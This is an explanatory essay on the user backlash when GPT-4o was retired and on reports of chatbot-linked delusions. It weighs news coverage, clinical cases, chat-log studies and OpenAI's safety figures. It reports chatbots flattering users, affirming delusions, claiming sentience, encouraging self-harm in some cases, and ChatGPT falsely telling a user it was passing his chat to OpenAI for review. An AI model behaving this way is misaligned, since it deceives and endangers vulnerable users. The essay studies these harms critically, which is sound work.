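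The campaigners reject the charge of sycophancy. In a press release, the #keep4o community called GPT-4o a "cognitive prosthetic" that helps its users engage with other people. That may be true for some of them, but the release is an unreliable source on the research. It cites Lai's study as proof of a neurological form of bereavement, but Lai analysed posts on X and collected no neurological data.

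Reddit users ridiculed many of the mourners. Lin describes GPT-5 supporters who dismissed them as people who only chat with ChatGPT instead of doing real work, or who turn to AI because they are lonely and unloved. She objects that this also made it easy to ignore complaints about performance and choice. The ridicule may also have affected what people wrote, since anyone who expected mockery had a reason to talk about workflows rather than grief, or to say nothing.

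Much of the dispute depends on what "attachment" and "addiction" mean. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues reviewed 12 studies of robots and chatbots for the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. They concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies fall short of showing either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. As Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, explains, an attachment bond in psychology has four functions:

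- The person wants to stay close to the other.
- The person turns to the other for comfort in distress.
- The person uses the other as a secure base from which to explore the world.
- Separation causes distress.

Problematic use means losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite conflict and harm.

By these standards, a typical grief post is good evidence of distress at separation and often some evidence of comfort-seeking. It rarely shows whether the model gave its user the confidence to do more in the world, or whether the user had tried and failed to cut down. The review was not exhaustive, and the researchers had lost the logs of their original search. Too little evidence of attachment also doesn't mean that attachment does not exist, but it is a good reason to avoid diagnosing people from their posts.

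Grief can't settle the dispute because people grieve for both good and harmful relationships, so both sides would expect it. Following the same people for months after the loss would give better evidence, to see whether they found other support, had more time for friends, or got worse.

### The problem for designers

OpenAI deliberately made GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o. A less flattering model may protect users who would otherwise get praise for a reckless plan. It may also distress users, possibly the same ones, who are attached to the old model and can no longer turn to it when upset. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o, it relieved some of that distress but also returned the more flattering model to the users who had missed it enough to protest and pay.

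Naito recommends staged rollouts and a short period when both models are available. Lai suggests optional access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. Companies have done little of this deliberately. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that no platform had designed an ending for these relationships, although users report grief comparable to that of losing a person.

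Giving users longer to say goodbye means they go on using the old model, which is a problem if it is harmful. Naito also points out that safety changes become harder to make once many users are attached, so he wants companies to measure attachment before and during a launch. Carrying a personality over to a new model may not be possible. An OpenAI developer explained that GPT-4o's character could not be reproduced, because random factors in each training run affect a model's personality.

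OpenAI's warmth settings are a reasonable compromise and will help people who miss GPT-4o's tone. They will do less for people who miss how often it agreed with them. A post that calls the new model "cold" could have come from either group.

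## Reports of delusional spirals and the press coverage they drew

Partners and relatives write most of the posts about delusion, whereas people who mourn a model write about their own loss. The best-known example is the thread "Chatgpt induced psychosis", which drew wide attention on r/ChatGPT in the week before 4 May 2025. A 27-year-old teacher wrote that her partner believed ChatGPT was giving him the answers to the universe. She had read his chats and thought ChatGPT was talking to him as if he were the next messiah. Many people replied with similar stories about relatives who believed they had a sacred mission or had awakened a conscious being in the software.

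### The five cases in Rolling Stone

Rolling Stone brought the thread to a wider audience on 4 May with Miles Klee's *People are losing loved ones to AI-fueled spiritual fantasies*. The article describes five people:

| Person described | Who told the story | Link to the thread | Documents the reporter saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man who felt watched and believed he had learned profound secrets | His estranged wife, 41 | None stated | None mentioned |
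| A man who said ChatGPT was teaching him to talk to God | His partner, the teacher | She wrote the original post | None mentioned |
| A mechanic who believed he had brought ChatGPT to life | His wife | She commented on it | A photo of one exchange |
| A woman who talked to "God and angels" through ChatGPT | Her estranged husband | None stated | None mentioned |
| A man puzzled by a persona that kept coming back after he deleted his history | The man himself | None stated | His transcripts |

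Only two of the five cases clearly came from the thread, and four were second-hand. In all four, the relationship had broken down or was at risk. That doesn't make the accounts false, since a delusion can easily end a marriage. The one first-hand case is the least clear. The man had a history of mental-health problems, but he knew that ChatGPT was not sentient by any established definition, and he asked whether he was delusional. Klee wrote that the people in the thread's stories all seemed to share "a complete disconnection from reality", but this evidence can't establish that.

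### How other outlets repeated the article

Several outlets retold Klee's article and introduced errors. In Futurism's *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions*, Tangermann attributed the teacher's quotes about her tearful partner to the 41-year-old woman. He also wrote that the 41-year-old's husband had been talking to ChatGPT, where Klee had written only "AI". VICE's *ChatGPT Is Giving People Extreme Spiritual Delusions* split the mechanic into two people, one who had awakened ChatGPT and another who had received blueprints for a teleporter.

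The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, keeps a database of AI incidents. One entry, *ChatGPT-Induced Religious Psychosis Sparks Mental Health Concerns*, relies on Reddit posts and the Rolling Stone feature. It says users reported their own delusions, although relatives told most of the stories, and it treats the testimonies and expert comments as confirmation that ChatGPT caused harm. The entry is labelled as AI-generated, and the OECD warns readers not to present it as the organisation's official view.

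These reports describe the same few people, though someone who found them in a search might think they were independent. Tangermann added one new comment, from a Reddit user with schizophrenia who was stable on medication. The user expected ChatGPT to keep affirming their thoughts if they became psychotic.

### The order of events

Slashdot, a technology news site, ran the headline *After Reddit Thread on 'ChatGPT-Induced Psychosis', OpenAI Rolls Back GPT4o Update*. But the rollback probably began before the thread took off. OpenAI started undoing the update on Sunday 27 April, while Klee, in an article published the following Sunday, dated the thread's spread only to "this week". Neither article suggests that the thread prompted the rollback.

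The April update also can't have started most of these cases. The 41-year-old's husband was using AI to write messages to her by 2022, and the couple separated in August 2023, nine months before OpenAI released GPT-4o. GPT-4o may have affected him later, but his wife heard his strangest claims in February 2025, two months before the update.

The teacher said her partner changed over four or five weeks, but the sycophantic version was live for less than a week. Even if he was still changing on the day the article appeared, the change must have started by 6 April, 18 days before the update.

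She also said she had convinced him that the update had problems, and that he had switched to an earlier model and become less extreme. This is some evidence that the model mattered, but her arguments may have helped too, or he may have become more careful about what he told her.

A better-documented case began in May 2025, after the rollback, when ChatGPT persuaded a man named Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. It kept this up for nearly a month. With Brooks's permission, Adler (2025), a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed more than a million words of the chats in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages.

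### The causal argument

The phrase "ChatGPT-induced psychosis" compresses an argument with several steps. In full, and with the remedy that many readers draw from it, the argument is:

1. The person became deluded.
2. The chatbot affirmed the false beliefs.
3. Sycophancy explains why it did so.
4. The affirmation caused the illness or made it worse.
5. A less sycophantic model would therefore reduce the harm.

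The evidence is strongest for the first two.

### Evidence that people became deluded

Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that persists despite conflicting evidence. Psychosis is broader and can include hallucinations, disorganised thinking and difficulty functioning. A relative can report a bizarre remark but often can't tell how firmly the person believes it. The 41-year-old sometimes wondered whether her husband's interest in science fiction was shaping how he interpreted events.

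Clinicians have since described cases they assessed themselves. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 26-year-old woman who was admitted to a psychiatric hospital with delusions after long sessions with GPT-4o. The paper cites the Rolling Stone article as background, but the case is independent of it. Olsen and colleagues reviewed psychiatrists' notes and found 38 patients for whom chatbot use may have been harmful.

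Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, analysed 43 cases, according to the institute's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025). Their report, *Manipulating Minds*, called the available evidence "sparse and uneven" and found that most of the people affected had earlier mental-health conditions or delusions, although a minority might not have. So some chatbot users become deluded, but these studies can't confirm any particular post on r/ChatGPT.

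### What the chatbots wrote

The mechanic's wife showed Rolling Stone a photo of an exchange in which ChatGPT told her husband that he was ready to "awaken" and offered to explain why he had been chosen. Complete chat logs are much better evidence than a single exchange.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on logs from 19 people who had reported psychological harm, some of them through a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Most of the chats (81%) were with GPT-4o, though the researchers couldn't identify the model for nine participants.

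The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 labels for what users and chatbots did. A language model then applied the labels to every message. The researchers checked 560 of its decisions by hand, and 78% matched the human majority.

The study found signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. Chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was several times more likely to return it and to imply that it was sentient. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation also tended to last more than twice as long. The romantic messages may not be the cause, since people who are already absorbed may both write such messages and stay longer.

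The chatbot responded inconsistently to 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm. It discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of them, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10%.

These logs leave little doubt that chatbots have affirmed delusions. They don't show how often this happens, because Moore and colleagues recruited people who had been harmed and excluded logs without evidence of delusion. Journalists also referred some participants, so the study partly covers cases already in the news.

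### Sycophancy and other explanations

Moore and colleagues classify more than 70% of chatbot messages as sycophantic in one part of their paper and more than 80% in another. But they count summarising what the user has just said as sycophancy, which a good therapist also does, and these summaries alone appeared in 36% of chatbot messages. The study had no comparison group of long, ordinary conversations, so it can't show that delusional ones contain more sycophancy.

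Other causes could produce the same replies. A user may ask for fiction, and a model that writes it is following instructions. The woman in the case reported by Pierre and colleagues, for example, told ChatGPT to use "magical realism energy". Models also make false statements about themselves. When Brooks wanted to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely claimed to be passing the conversation to OpenAI for review.

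Still, chatbots' general tendency to affirm users is well established. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. For one test, the researchers chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

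These questions were about everyday conduct, not delusions. Tech Edition's *AI chatbots linked to rise in delusional thinking, report warns* describes a closer test, in which five models received prompts from fictional users who were paranoid or distressed. The models' responses varied widely, and Grok 4.1 gave some of the most troubling answers. This suggests that the affirmation depends on the model as well as what the user asks for.

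### Cause or amplifier

A common reply to the threads is that chatbots only amplify a vulnerability that was already there. Nate Sharadin of the Center for AI Safety suggested in the Rolling Stone article that people with existing tendencies now have a partner that is always available to share their delusions. Stevie Chancellor, a co-author of the chat-log study, told Scientific American, in *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, that AI can spark a downward spiral but does not create the biological predisposition.

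A researcher interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) distinguishes a catalyst, which triggers symptoms in someone with no history of psychosis, from an amplifier, which worsens existing ones. It is very hard to prove that a chatbot was a catalyst, especially from media reports. This is a good objection to the word "induced", but an amplifier is also a cause. If a vulnerable man would have stayed well without the chatbot, or recovered sooner, then it has harmed him.

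A more serious objection is that the cases could be coincidence. If 20 in every 100,000 adults have a first psychotic episode each year, 100,000 of 500 million users would have one each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Many of them would talk to it as they became ill, and their families would find the chats afterwards.

The woman Pierre and colleagues described had no history of psychosis, but she took a prescribed stimulant, had gone without sleep for 36 hours and described herself as prone to magical thinking. She asked GPT-4o to help her find a digital version of her brother, who had died three years earlier. ChatGPT first warned her that it could not replace him. As the night went on, it told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was not crazy. She was in hospital hours later, where she recovered with antipsychotic medication, and she went home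 after seven days.

Three months later she became deluded again. By then her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, she had again slept little, and ChatGPT had moved her to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". This time the delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement. Pierre and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT helped to form the first delusion, but they accept that the relapse supports a less causal role. Still, encouragement may have mattered the first time, because one episode may leave a person more prone to another.

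Dolan's *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (2026) reported that 61% of AI psychosis cases in one large medical centre's health records involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. These patients may be especially susceptible, or they may simply be younger and use chatbots more.

The only randomised evidence here comes from Cheng and colleagues, who ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute and read either a sycophantic reply or one that disagreed with them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The sycophantic chatbot made them about 25% more convinced they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also trusted the sycophantic models more and were more inclined to use them again.

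Affirmation can therefore strengthen a belief, even in people with no particular vulnerability. An earlier version of the paper (2025) concluded that anyone can be susceptible. That is reasonable for quarrels, but overconfidence after a short chat is very different from psychosis. The "dependence" in the title reflects things like willingness to return to the model, which is also far from addiction.

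Together, the experiments and chat logs make it likely that affirmation worsens some delusions. There is much weaker evidence that it causes psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

### OpenAI's estimate of 0.07%

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental-health emergency related to psychosis or mania. This is the most widely quoted number on the subject. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculated that it amounts to about 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15%, or about 1.2 million people, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

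The 560,000 people are not diagnosed patients. OpenAI warns that a system looking for something this rare will flag some people wrongly. As a hypothetical example, if 30 of every 100,000 users showed such signs, the system might correctly flag 24 of them and wrongly flag 46 of the other 99,970. That error rate is below 0.05%, yet about two-thirds of the 70 people flagged, who make up 0.07% of users, would be mistakes. The system may also miss people who hide their symptoms or describe them in unusual ways.

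The estimate has no comparison group either. It doesn't show how many of the same people would have had symptoms without ChatGPT, or whether its users have more symptoms than similar people who don't use it. So it can't show that ChatGPT causes psychosis or that it is harmless. It does show that even a rare failure in how the model handles delusions could affect many people each week.

### Safeguards and later models

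OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October 2025 with advice from more than 170 clinicians. It trained the model to recognise distress, avoid affirming beliefs with no basis in reality and direct people towards other help. ChatGPT also began to suggest breaks during long sessions and route sensitive conversations to safer models. OpenAI added emotional reliance and psychiatric emergencies to its standard safety tests, as the checks it ran before the April update had not covered them.

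Automated graders found a much larger improvement than clinicians did. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the automated scores, which rose from 27% to 93% acceptable answers on delusions, psychosis and mania, and from 51% to 98% on emotional reliance. OpenAI had built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which partly explains the low starting scores. When clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult mental-health conversations, they found 39% fewer undesirable answers. Platformer pointed out that the clinicians disagreed with one another up to 29% of the time about whether an answer was desirable.

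OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 system card* shows that the new tests became part of the safety review before release, and the company reported better scores again for GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, says that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests, including some drawn from real use. This claim is about safety in general and gives little information about delusions.

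Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5 still produced sycophantic and delusional messages in their logs, though they had too little data to compare it with GPT-4o. Cheng and colleagues found that whether a reply sounded warm or machine-like had no significant effect on participants' judgments, so a colder tone is unlikely to help unless the model also disagrees when it should.

A less sycophantic model would plausibly reduce the harm, but nobody has shown this directly. OpenAI's tests grade the model's answers, and a better answer may not help someone who is already convinced. To find out, OpenAI would need to follow users over time and compare how many became ill while using different models.
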